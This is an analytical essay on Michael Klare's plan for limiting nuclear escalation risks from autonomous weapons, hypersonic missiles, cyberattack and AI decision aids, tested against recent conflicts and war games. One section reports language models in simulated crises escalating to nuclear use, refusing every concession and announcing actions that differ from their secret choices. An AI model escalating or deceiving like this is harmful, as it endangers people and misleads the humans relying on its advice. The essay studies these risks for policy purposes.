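# Michael Klare's stepwise plan for limiting the nuclear dangers of AI and other new military technologies

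## The proposal and the four escalation scenarios behind it

Michael Klare's *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies* is a plan for keeping new military technologies from turning a conventional war between great powers into a nuclear one. It appeared in the December 2020 issue of *Arms Control Today*, the journal of the Arms Control Association, a Washington organisation that argues for limits on weapons. The plan covers autonomous weapons, hypersonic missiles, cyberattacks and software that advises commanders. For each, Klare sketches how a war between any two of China, Russia and the United States could become nuclear without either side wanting it.

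Klare was a joint professor of peace and world security studies at five Massachusetts institutions from 1985 to 2018, then became a senior visiting fellow at the Association. The plan followed four of his articles in the same journal, on autonomous weapons (March 2019), hypersonic missiles (June 2019), cyberattack (November 2019) and the automation of nuclear command (April 2020). Before the fourth article appeared, a reader complained that the first had left out the strategic risks of giving AI a role in command, in a letter the journal printed as *Keep Human Control Over New Weapons* (2019). In February 2023 the Association collected the series in one report, Klare's *Assessing the Dangers* (2023), with the plan as chapter 6.

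Klare's central complaint is that governments and campaigners were not working on the most dangerous part of the problem, the added risk of nuclear escalation. Talks on "killer robots" under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, dealt mainly with whether such machines can tell soldiers from civilians. UN discussions on cyberspace aimed to protect critical infrastructure. The Pentagon's AI principles of February 2020 concerned safe and ethical use. Klare calls all of this valuable but says none of it addresses the escalation risk. The gap is real, because an autonomous weapon could obey the laws of war and still destroy a military radar that an enemy relies on to warn of nuclear attack.

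The plan's steps follow a rough order. The first is to raise awareness, and the second is to hold unofficial meetings of experts (Track 2 diplomacy), which government advisers and former officials can later join (Track 1.5). Next come official strategic stability talks, then unilateral measures, and finally agreements between states, which begin as non-binding pledges and end as binding limits.

### Stability, the firebreak and entanglement

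Klare's argument rests on the Cold War idea of strategic stability, a condition in which nuclear-armed states have no incentive to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis because each expects devastating retaliation. Stability depends on each side's confidence that its weapons would survive an attack and that its leaders could still order a response. American and Soviet leaders also tried to maintain a nuclear firebreak, a barrier between conventional and nuclear fighting. Klare counts the hotline of 1963, the arms limits that began in 1972 and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles among the measures that helped maintain this barrier.

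Klare worries most about nuclear C3I (also called NC3), the command, control, communications and intelligence systems that warn of nuclear attack and carry launch orders. A state that loses them may be unable to retaliate even if all its missiles are intact. C3I is hard to keep out of a conventional war because nuclear and conventional forces share systems or sites, so an attack on one can look like an attack on the other. James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this entanglement.

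*Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) gives examples from the United States, Russia and China. American early-warning satellites and radars watch for nuclear missiles and also trigger defences against conventional ones. Russian radars that warn of nuclear attack also track objects in space, which gives the United States a reason to strike the radars to protect its satellites. Some Chinese bases run both nuclear and conventional missile brigades, and China's DF-26 missile can reportedly carry either kind of warhead.

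Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, describes three ways a strike on a shared system can lead to nuclear use. One is crisis instability, in which a state fears that it is about to lose its nuclear forces and feels pressure to use them first. This applies mainly to Russia and China. Another is misinterpreted warning, in which a state mistakes a conventional attack for preparation for a nuclear one. Acton gives an example in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*. Russia might attack American early-warning satellites to help its conventional missiles get past the defences in Europe, and Washington, having lost its warning of nuclear attack, could conclude that Russia was preparing one.

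In Acton's remaining mechanism, the "damage-limitation window", U.S. leaders might correctly understand that the attack was conventional but still fear that, without those sensors, they could not destroy enemy missiles if the war later turned nuclear. They would then feel pressure to act while they could. Acton later added that the United States could not in fact disarm Russia or China, but that its leaders might still be reluctant to give up the option.

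Acton and colleagues also describe steps a frightened government might take before firing, which Klare's short scenarios leave out. Russia might disperse its mobile missiles, put bombers on alert or issue threats, and Washington could read any of these as preparation for a strike. China has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, but dispersing its mobile missiles could cause the same alarm. Escalation of this kind would take several moves, leaving more chances to stop it than Klare's wording suggests.

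### Three attacks that could look nuclear

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In Klare's scenario, one side releases swarms of them in the air and at sea to hunt the other's ships, submarines, air-defence radars, missile batteries and command centres. The attacker wants to win the conventional fight. The defender loses contact with command centres, some of which also house nuclear C3I, and cannot tell whether the attacker intends to stop there. If the defender's leaders decide that a nuclear strike is coming, they may launch their nuclear weapons rather than lose them.

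The danger is clearest in anti-submarine warfare, where a state may be unable to tell whether an operation is directed at its attack submarines or at those that carry its nuclear missiles. Acton and colleagues expect uncrewed vehicles to make this worse, since commanders can use them more aggressively when no crew is at risk. Crewed ships and aircraft could provoke the same misreading, but autonomy makes such attacks easier to order and, when vehicles operate in swarms, larger.

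Hypersonic missiles manoeuvre and fly at more than five times the speed of sound (Mach 5). Klare expects an attacker to fire them early, at much the same targets. In *An 'Arms Race in Speed'*, Klare (2019) distinguishes two doubts the defender would then face. Warhead ambiguity is uncertainty about whether an incoming missile carries a nuclear or conventional warhead. Target ambiguity arises even when the defender knows the warheads are conventional, because the strike may be destroying the systems the defender would need to detect and answer a nuclear one. Concern about warhead ambiguity led the US Congress to bar funding for hypersonic gliders launched on intercontinental missiles, and helped push the Pentagon towards medium-range weapons.

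A cyberattack would come earliest, just before the fighting or as it starts. The attacker would break into warning and command networks to weaken the defence against a conventional assault. Many of those networks also warn of nuclear attack and connect leaders with nuclear forces, so the defender would lose some of its warning and command capacity when it most expects an attack. Klare (2019), in *Cyber Battles, Nuclear Outcomes?*, points out that malicious software may do harm without ever running, because leaders who suspect that an enemy has planted it may stop trusting their own warning data and assume the worst when the signals are unclear. Acton adds that a defender could think a program meant only for spying was a destructive attack.

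In all these cases, the attacker strikes for conventional reasons but hits something that also serves nuclear forces, and the defender mistakes the strike for the start of a nuclear attack. This is inadvertent escalation, a step towards nuclear use that the side provoking it did not intend. In the cyber scenario, a launch could also follow from declared policy without any misreading, because the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review listed cyberattacks on American nuclear C3I among the attacks that could justify a nuclear response.

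### How much of the danger comes from speed

Klare strongly emphasizes how short a hypersonic missile's flight is. One figure in the 2019 article, five minutes for a glider to cross 2,000 miles, cannot be right because it implies a speed of about 10.7 km per second, well above the roughly 8 km per second of a satellite in low orbit. Wright and Tracy (2023), in *Hypersonic Weapons-Part 1*, equate Mach 5 with 1.5 km per second for a glider at about 26 km altitude. At that more realistic speed, a missile covers 1,000 km in about 11 minutes.

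An ordinary ballistic missile, which coasts up out of the atmosphere and falls back, would probably arrive sooner. Wright and Tracy write in *Hypersonic Weapons*, the journal version of the same study, that a short-range missile on the most efficient path climbs to about a quarter of its range. For a range of 1,000 km, that is about 250 km. Coasting up to that height takes about three and three-quarter minutes and falling back takes the same, for a total of about seven and a half minutes. Both estimates exclude the booster's burn time.

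The real gap is smaller, because a glider starts out faster than Mach 5 and slows down on the way. In Wright and Tracy's model of air-launched weapons, gliders that slow to Mach 5 before their final dive take about as long as ballistic missiles at ranges of 800 to 900 km. At 1,200 km, the glider arrives over 90 seconds later than a ballistic missile with a lighter, manoeuvrable warhead. Engineers can build faster gliders, but a ballistic missile on a flattened path still meets less drag. Tracy and Wright (2020), in *Modelling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, found that ballistic missiles also arrive first over intercontinental distances.

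Speed therefore accounts for little of what is new, and distance affects warning time far more. An intercontinental missile gives a defender as much as 30 minutes, and the Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Hypersonic Weapons and Alternatives* (2023) puts hypersonic flights from thousands of kilometres away at roughly 15 to 30 minutes. Either type of missile takes around ten minutes from a launcher 1,000 km away.

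Gliders do make detection harder. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) says the United States would probably see the booster's launch but could not predict where the glider was heading. A defender that depends on ground radar is worse off. Wright and Tracy estimate that radar can pick up a glider at about 400 km or somewhat more, which leaves around four and a half minutes at Mach 5. The ballistic missile in the example would rise above the target's horizon within its first minute, so a powerful enough radar could follow it for nearly the whole flight. Against a glider, such a defender therefore loses perhaps two or three minutes of warning and has no firm idea of the target.

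Warhead ambiguity does not depend on speed. Leaders cannot tell whether an incoming DF-26, a ballistic missile, carries a nuclear or conventional warhead, and the same is true of any dual-capable glider. Ten more minutes of warning would not settle the question, because a missile's flight does not show what it carries. Extra time does help leaders find out whether an alarm is false.

### Bad advice and machines that react to each other

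Klare's scenario for AI decision aids can begin with such an alarm, without an attack on anyone's command systems. As fighting speeds up, commanders come to rely on decision-support systems, software that interprets battlefield data and recommends actions. The main example in Klare (2020), *'Skynet' Revisited*, is the Pentagon's Joint All-Domain Command and Control project, a network for pooling sensor data from every service. Klare expects it to eventually advise commanders on how best to respond to enemy moves. Conventional forces would use it first, but General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described it and the nuclear command system as "intertwined". Klare infers that data from a conventional battle could feed into the assessment of the nuclear threat and raise the alert level.

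Such software could give bad advice if an enemy hacked it or fed it false signals. It might detect a troop movement but be unable to determine whether it was a routine rotation. It would also have almost no real data to learn from, because nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Klare was describing the narrow pattern-recognition systems of 2020, and newer AI models handle political context much better, but the shortage of data remains. RAND's *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?* (2018) had already warned that AI could make nuclear war more likely without directly controlling the weapons.

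The standard historical example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet lieutenant colonel on duty on 26 September 1983 when the missile-warning system registered five incoming missiles. Petrov correctly judged the signal to be an error and reported a false alarm, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) recounts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Pairing AI and Nukes Will Lead Our Autonomous Doomsday* quotes his later explanation: "We are wiser than the computers. We created them."

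Klare concludes that machines are incapable of such doubt, but one incident cannot prove that. The 1983 case does show that a human check worked because the human distrusted the machine. Klare also warns of automation bias, the tendency of people under stress to trust a computer's advice over their own judgement. An officer or president who had the final decision but deferred to the software would not have caught the 1983 error.

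In the worst version, both sides use automated systems. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has warned of a "flash war", which Klare compares to a stock-market flash crash, in which trading programs react to one another faster than people can step in. One country's system misidentifies an enemy movement as a sign of attack and prompts preparations to retaliate. The other country's system detects those preparations, also classifies them as a sign of attack, and prompts preparations that appear to confirm the first system's mistake. Klare thinks China, Russia and the United States will probably all automate without telling each other how their systems work, so neither side would know what its opponent's software was reacting to.

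The other technologies make this more likely. Klare expects fear of hypersonic strikes to persuade military leaders that people are too slow to judge an incoming attack and that machines should do it instead. A cyberattack on the sensors would then feed those machines false data.

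## How far wars, war games and critics bear out the scenarios

A government that wanted to follow Klare's plan would first have to decide which dangers deserve its effort. China, Russia and the United States have not fought one another since Klare published it, so the evidence about these dangers comes from smaller wars, war games and surveys.

### Drone strikes on nuclear-related targets

In May 2024 Ukrainian drones attacked two Russian early-warning radar stations, one at Armavir in the south and one near Orsk, close to Kazakhstan. Satellite images showed damage at Armavir. Russia's published 2020 doctrine had listed attacks that would undermine its nuclear response among the possible grounds for using nuclear weapons. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones, which it had smuggled into Russia in trucks, at air bases housing bombers that can carry nuclear weapons.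 Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that it hit about 20 and destroyed around ten of them.

Russia did not use nuclear weapons after either attack, so hitting a shared system does not automatically lead to nuclear war. We can learn much less from these cases about a war between great powers. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had no reason to fear a Ukrainian nuclear strike. Russia also kept most of its radars, land-based missiles and submarines. In Klare's scenario, swarms hit many such targets at once, and the country that sent them could follow up with a nuclear attack. Autonomy also played only a small part in the attacks on Russia. Ukraine chose the targets of the June raid in advance, and operators flew the drones remotely, with software as a backup if the signal failed.

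The fighting between India and Pakistan from 7 to 10 May 2025 is a better test because both countries have nuclear weapons. On the last day, India struck Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, near the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the authority that controls the weapons, and the defence minister then denied that one was planned. The two countries agreed a ceasefire the same day.

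Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, makes a stronger claim about this fighting in the association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). Kimball warns that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting could attack nuclear-related infrastructure and provoke nuclear retaliation, then adds that India "launched such an attack" in 2025. Kimball gives no source, and the public record supports only half of the claim. Nur Khan lies near a nuclear headquarters, but press accounts of the strikes on Pakistani air bases describe missiles such as the BrahMos, a cruise missile that flies to a target people have chosen. India also used Harop drones, which can home in on radar signals by themselves, but it said their targets were air-defence radars. India's air force denied hitting Kirana Hills, a site that analysts associate with Pakistan's nuclear programme. The episode is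 good evidence that entanglement can arise in a war between nuclear powers, but it reveals little about autonomous weapons.

The conflict also lasted four days and had limited aims, and neither side was hunting the other's missile submarines, where the risk of misreading is probably greatest. Three episodes without nuclear use are also too few to rule out a serious risk. If each had carried a one-in-twenty chance of nuclear use, there would still have been about an 86 per cent chance that all three ended without it.

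### Missiles that could carry either warhead

Russia has fired two kinds of missile at Ukraine that raise the problem of warhead ambiguity. It first used the Kinzhal, an air-launched ballistic missile, in March 2022. It first used the Oreshnik, a longer-range, ground-launched ballistic missile, against Dnipro on 21 November 2024. Both fly at hypersonic speed and can carry nuclear warheads. Neither is a glider, so their use provides little evidence about the detection problems that gliders would create.

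Russia warned the United States before the Oreshnik launch. The Pentagon said the warning came shortly beforehand, through a channel the two countries keep for reducing nuclear risk. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said an automatic message went out 30 minutes ahead. Moscow apparently saw some danger that the Americans would misread the launch, and it had a simple way to reduce that danger.

Russia's half-hour warning to the United States worked because American forces were not the target. A state planning a surprise strike on them would not have sent one. Ukraine, which was the target, could not have responded with nuclear weapons even if it had feared a nuclear strike. By 2024 it had also experienced more than two years of attacks by Russian missiles that could have carried nuclear warheads but did not. Leaders in the first hours of a war between great powers would have no such record to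 draw on, so Klare's concern about warhead ambiguity remains largely untested.

### Cyberattack in a war game

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, studied cyberattack by running an experimental war game with 580 players in 115 teams, at venues that included universities, military colleges and an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Most players were American and more than half were senior professionals, though only about one in six claimed nuclear expertise.

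Each team acted as the cabinet of an invented nuclear state. In the first crisis, an equally strong neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and sent in security forces. In the second, the neighbour invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces. The researchers randomly gave some teams a cyber "exploit", which would probably cut the enemy off from its nuclear weapons for a time. They also randomly gave some teams a "vulnerability", meaning intelligence reported that the enemy had such an exploit against them.

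| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the second crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

None of the teams with only a vulnerability used nuclear weapons, though they should have been among the quickest to do so if fear of losing control pushes leaders to strike first. Many of their players said the vulnerability made them more cautious, in some cases because they doubted that their own weapons would work.

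Teams with a cyber exploit behaved more dangerously than those without one. In the second crisis, 82 per cent of teams with only an exploit used it, as did 92 per cent of those that also had a vulnerability. Just over 30 per cent of teams without an exploit still included one in their plans. Having a way to disable the enemy's nuclear forces also encouraged teams to attack those forces by other means. Of the 43 teams that described plans to disable the enemy's nuclear forces in the second crisis, 20 relied on the exploit alone, 19 combined it with other kinds of attack, and four left it out.

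These results contradict one part of Klare's argument, that leaders who suspect an enemy of planting malicious software will assume the worst. In the game, suspicion mostly led to restraint, and the aggression came from teams' overconfidence in their own cyber weapons. But the game did not test Klare's main cyber scenario, in which a government's warning systems fail during a war. The teams knew of a weakness, but nobody attacked them through it and no live opponent responded to their moves. Nuclear use was also rare, at 9 per cent of games in the second crisis, or about ten teams at most, and the percentages in the last column rest on very few cases. The researchers had also deliberately made the exploit more powerful than a real one was likely to be.

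The vulnerability did create a different danger. To make sure they could retaliate, some teams planned to let lower-level commanders launch nuclear weapons or to automate the launch. One team authorized commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons for a successful cyberattack on the command system, and planned to tell the enemy so. Fear of hacking could thus give a state a reason to remove the human checks it would need in a false alarm.

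How a country builds its networks may matter as much as its enemy's weapons. Schneider (2026) argues that highly centralised command systems can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, while entangled and complex ones make inadvertent escalation more likely. In the 2023 study, Schneider and colleagues recommended networks with fewer central hubs and more alternative routes, partly because an attacker who is unsure of success has less reason to try.

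### AI advice in a nuclear crisis

Klare (2026) returns to the danger of bad advice from machines in *AI Goes to War*, a March 2026 article for *The Nation*. He writes, without naming a study, that models such as Claude, ChatGPT and Llama have all tended to favour escalation in war games, "including the precipitous use of nuclear weapons".

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), published a month earlier, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear states in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced what they meant to do, then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. There were 30 options, from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not know that this was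 an accident.

In 95 per cent of the games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, and in 76 per cent at least one threatened a strategic nuclear attack. Full nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident turned a less extreme choice into total war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something, even when losing.

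Klare's phrase "all of these models" is too strong. Llama was not in Payne's study, and GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17 per cent of its games without a deadline, though it used them in every game with one. Payne notes that the deadlines came as part of particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Still, a military that tested a model only without time pressure could badly misjudge how it would behave when missiles might be on the way.

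The human teams in the cyber game used nuclear weapons far less often than the language models in Payne's game. The two games are too different to compare directly, since Payne's could run for 40 turns and ended with a winner. But Payne also cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive.

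Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that games between language models show how the models behave but very little about how people would fight a nuclear war. They suspect that the models escalate because their training text contains much more about threats and resolve than about backing down or accepting defeat. The objection is a good reason not to use Payne's results to predict what presidents will do, but it matters less for Klare's argument, which is about the software. A more serious limitation for Klare's purposes is that Payne's models made the decisions themselves, whereas a decision-support system advises people who can reject its recommendations.

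Games with human players are less alarming. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran crisis simulations in 2023 with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that changing what players knew about a rival's use of AI had no observable effect on their strategy. Klare expects trouble when neither side understands the other's systems, but these players seem to have coped with that uncertainty. They did not, however, face two automated systems reacting to each other faster than people could follow.

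Armed forces already use AI in nuclear organisations, though they disclose little about how. In March 2026 the commander of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, said that AI and machine learning were "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help to analyse large streams of data. In October 2024 an earlier commander welcomed AI's potential to integrate conventional and nuclear capabilities more effectively, which supports Klare's view that the two kinds of system are becoming more closely linked. Kimball quotes both statements in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Neither confirms Klare's expectation, in the March article, that AI will draw up a president's options for responding to an attack.

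Something close to Klare's scenario may already have occurred. In September 2026 CNN reported that AI had produced false intelligence about a Chinese ship during the American war with Iran. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, uses the incident to argue that having a person make the final decision is not enough protection. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, goes further and treats the danger of war between the two nuclear powers as real. War did not follow, so the incident is better evidence that false AI-generated intelligence can enter a military system than that commanders will act on it.

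### Whether technology is the real cause

Some scholars think Klare's plan starts in the wrong place. Caitlin Talmadge, a political scientist, argued from Cold War evidence in 2019 that new technology is seldom an independent cause of escalation. She said leaders' political aims and military strategies matter more, and often determine which technologies they build. Todd Sechser, Neil Narang and Talmadge made a related argument that year about how much the effects of new weapons depend on politics.

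*New Technologies & Strategic Stability* (Chyba, 2020) gives an older example, the Cold War practice of putting several nuclear warheads on one missile. In silos, such missiles were destabilising, because an enemy could hope to destroy many warheads with one or two of its own and so had a reason to strike first. When the missiles were on submarines that an enemy could not find, it had much less reason to do so. By this reasoning, the main danger in hunting an enemy's missile submarines comes from the decision to hunt them, with or without uncrewed vehicles. The battlefield cases fit this view fairly well, since Ukraine and India both decided to hit sensitive targets and neither needed an autonomous weapon to do it.

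Herbert Lin, a Stanford specialist in cyber policy, applies similar reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025). He objects that most discussion considers only the risks. AI that predicts when a missile part will fail is useful and fairly safe, and AI might also help officers resolve conflicting warning signals more quickly. Lin adds that nobody can judge the risk without looking at a country's nuclear forces as a whole. A false alarm is especially dangerous if a country keeps missiles in vulnerable silos, because it may feel it has to launch them before they are destroyed. If that country gave up its silos, the same faulty software would be less likely to start a war.

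Lin does take Klare's concerns seriously, however. In November 1979 someone loaded a training tape into a working American warning computer, which then displayed a realistic but imaginary attack. Lin thinks an AI system combining the sensor data would almost certainly have taken the attack for real, because the tape supplied all the evidence the system would look for. Spotting the error required someone who could look beyond the data. Lin also argues that an AI system authorized to attack satellites that support both conventional and nuclear forces would add to nuclear risk, even if it were not part of any nuclear command system. Klare makes a very similar argument.

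Research on deliberate threats raises a different challenge. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, surveyed more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened a nuclear attack if NATO intervened. Some read that people would decide whether to launch, others that an automated system would launch if it detected an intervention. Automation made the public 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would carry out the threat. It made the politicians nine points more likely to favour backing down.

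Schwartz and Horowitz call these effects modest, and the politicians did not on average find the automated threat more believable. The respondents also had to assume that the system existed, whereas a real government might suspect a bluff. Even so, the findings point to a gap in Klare's diagnosis, which mostly describes escalation that nobody wants and all sides have an interest in preventing. A leader who expects to win concessions by automating a launch has a reason to accept the danger, and explaining the danger more clearly might even make the threat look more useful. Schwartz and Horowitz themselves oppose such systems because of the risk of malfunction, hacking and misplaced trust in computers.

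Klare concedes to critics that the dangers are inseparable from rivalry among the great powers. That rivalry makes his plan harder to carry out, since governments will be least willing to restrain their weapons when relations are worst. But the weapons still matter, because even if political rivalry explains why two countries go to war, their warning systems and software affect what leaders believe is happening and how long they have to check it.

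Lin has since made a version of this argument with the psychologist Paul Slovic in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026). They warn that current AI can magnify people's blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. "Ordinary human fallibility—amplified by machines—may be enough to lead to catastrophe," they write. The cyber game gives this some support, since the players who trusted their new weapon too much took the greatest risks. If Slovic and Lin are right, reserving the launch decision for a person would leave much of the danger, because that person would still rely on information from machines.

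## The steps that come before any agreement

In Klare's plan, each step provides knowledge or trust that the next one needs. For example, officials can start their talks from limits that experts have worked out at unofficial meetings. Klare does not say how to tell when a step is complete, but each step's purpose suggests a test.

In December 2020 Klare placed unilateral measures after official talks, but in the 2023 version he moved them ahead. By then Washington had suspended its talks with Russia because of the invasion of Ukraine, and Klare chose to start with whatever looked most achievable. The drawback is that a government that acts before talking to its rival has to guess what the rival fears. It might work hard to show that its missiles carry conventional warheads when the other side is more worried about drones hunting its submarines.

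### Making the danger known

Klare asks for more research on how new weapons could cause escalation, and for more effort to present the findings to policymakers, including through hearings in the US Congress. This step succeeds when the people who plan attacks and buy military software in China, Russia and the United States take the danger into account.

Klare's model is a series of conferences that the German foreign ministry held in 2019, 2020 and 2021 under the title "Capturing Technology, Rethinking Arms Control". At the end of the 2020 conference, the foreign ministers of Germany, Sweden, Finland, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic declared their concern about "mounting risks for international peace and stability" from the misuse of new technologies. None of the five countries has its own nuclear weapons.

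The UN General Assembly has since involved far more governments. On 1 December 2025 it demanded that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) point out in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution.

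France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already promised in 2022 to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so ignorance does not explain those votes. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the Assembly's disarmament committee passed a broader resolution on military AI in November 2025 by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, and the one on nuclear command by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. Governments were much more willing to discuss military AI in general than its place in nuclear command, which is close to the imbalance Klare complained about in 2020.

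The broader resolution led to the first UN meeting on military AI, held in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare (2026) covered the meeting for *Arms Control Today* in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. In December 2026, 75 members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control over those weapons, according to *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*, a report in the Mexican newspaper *Zócalo*. No nuclear-armed state belongs to the treaty.

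Klare's plan barely considers the companies that build AI, but experts from such companies joined Nobel laureates, nuclear specialists and religious leaders at a Vatican gathering from 14 to 16 July 2026. Jason Pruet of OpenAI was on a panel about AI in nuclear weapon systems. In the Rome Declaration, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026), participants called on governments, AI developers and researchers "to act now". Developers can refuse some military work or attach conditions to it, so persuading them could have an effect even while governments hold back.

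Some senior officers understood the danger before Klare's plan appeared. In September 2019 Klare asked Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, about AI in nuclear command. Shanahan was enthusiastic about military AI but said nuclear command was the one area that gave him pause. He has since retired and written about the problem for *Arms Control Today*. The Pentagon has meanwhile brought AI further into its nuclear organisations, so an informed official is evidently not enough to hold a programme back.

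Publicity about a weapon's dangers may even build support for it. Klare observed in 2023 that officials in one country cite a rival's supposed progress to justify speeding up their own programmes. A campaigner can argue for limiting hypersonic missiles because they leave no time to respond, but a general who wants them can make the same point in a budget hearing. Exaggeration makes this worse. Klare's 2019 article gave an impossible five-minute flight time, which made the missiles seem more capable than they are. Campaigners who dwell on how completely hackers could paralyse an enemy's command system might likewise feed the overconfidence that made some teams in the cyber war game so dangerous.

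This effect is probably small. Governments follow each other's weapons tests through their own intelligence services, and would compete even without campaigners' warnings. But it does suggest that a useful warning would emphasise how an enemy might react to a new weapon. A navy already knows that drones could help it find submarines, but it may have thought less about what the enemy's leaders would do as they lost contact with one submarine after another.

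### Meetings of experts

Klare wants scientists, engineers and arms control specialists from the three powers to meet in neutral places and draft practical limits, for example on hypersonic missiles or on cyberattacks against command systems. Former officials and government advisers would join later, to give the proposals a better chance of serious attention. The meetings succeed when officials take up an idea from them.

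Klare's precedent is Pugwash, an organisation that has brought scientists from rival countries together since 1957. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista has traced how American scientists used such meetings in the 1960s to persuade Soviet colleagues that missile defences would drive both sides to build more missiles. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was still arguing for missile defence to President Johnson in 1967, but the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting it in 1972. The scientists were only one of several influences, and the change took most of a decade.

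Before Klare's plan appeared, Pugwash held a meeting on hypersonic weapons in Geneva in December 2019, with several dozen participants, and a workshop on cyber warfare the following month. Participants in the Geneva meeting discussed the technology, why states want it and the risks of deploying it. Klare doesn't mention officials taking up any proposal from the meeting, and no governments have since agreed to limit hypersonic missiles as a class.

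Unofficial meetings between Americans and Chinese have produced something more definite on AI, a glossary of terms. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing began a dialogue on AI and national security in 2019 and published the glossary in 2024. Klare had suggested in 2023 that governments could start building trust with something as simple as a common dictionary. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The experts' dialogue was already under way, but that does not show that the presidents got the idea from it.

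Other channels are open but deal with different subjects. In July 2026 Thomas Countryman, who chairs the Arms Control Association's board, spoke in Beijing about the security of nuclear materials at an annual US–China meeting. The organisers call it Track 2, although Klare's definition would make it Track 1.5 because Countryman is a former State Department official. The label matters less than whether any participant can still get a minister to listen.

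Secrecy limits all such meetings. Experts who have worked on a nuclear command system cannot legally describe its details, so the others can only guess how it would behave under attack. Chinese and Russian participants must also consider how their governments will react to what they say. That probably makes them less frank, though their governments may also pay more attention to what they report back.

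### Official talks

In Klare's strategic stability talks, diplomats, military officers and technical experts would learn how the other side sees the dangers before anyone negotiated limits. The talks would succeed if, for example, American planners learned which attacks on China's radars Beijing would interpret as the start of a nuclear strike, and changed their plans accordingly.

The United States and Russia came closest to this in 2021. They agreed in Geneva on 30 September to set up a working group on "capabilities and actions with strategic effects", a phrase broad enough to cover hypersonic missiles and cyberattacks. Biden suspended the talks after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, a decision Klare calls understandable. A year later the group had still not met. In June 2023 Washington offered to discuss nuclear arms control without preconditions. Moscow rejected the offer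 in January 2024, saying it would not separate the subject from Western support for Ukraine.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Perry World House, a global policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, names the war in Ukraine and American worries about China's nuclear build-up as key obstacles to extending it. The treaty did not address AI or cyberattacks, but it covered Russia's Avangard, a nuclear-armed hypersonic glider, because the intercontinental missile that carries it counted towards the limits. It also gave officials from both countries regular reasons to meet and exchange data, though Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

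American and Chinese officials have had less practice. They held one round of arms control talks in November 2023, and in July 2024 China broke off further talks to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. They also met once to discuss AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and issued no joint statement.

Washington and Beijing thus both gave up nuclear talks to protest about something else. A government that cancels talks can show its anger at once and with little visible harm, while the misunderstanding that the talks might have prevented may never happen. This is a serious weakness in the plan, because officials are most likely to lose the channel when relations are worsening and they need it most.

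After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a new AI dialogue with China and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Axios reported the news that month under the headline "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions". Talks about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could leave out early-warning radars and the software that advises commanders. The incident channel could be more relevant to Klare's scenarios, as long as military officers can use it and "incident" covers a false alarm from a military system. CNN reported the same month on false intelligence about a Chinese ship, the kind of event such a channel would need to handle.

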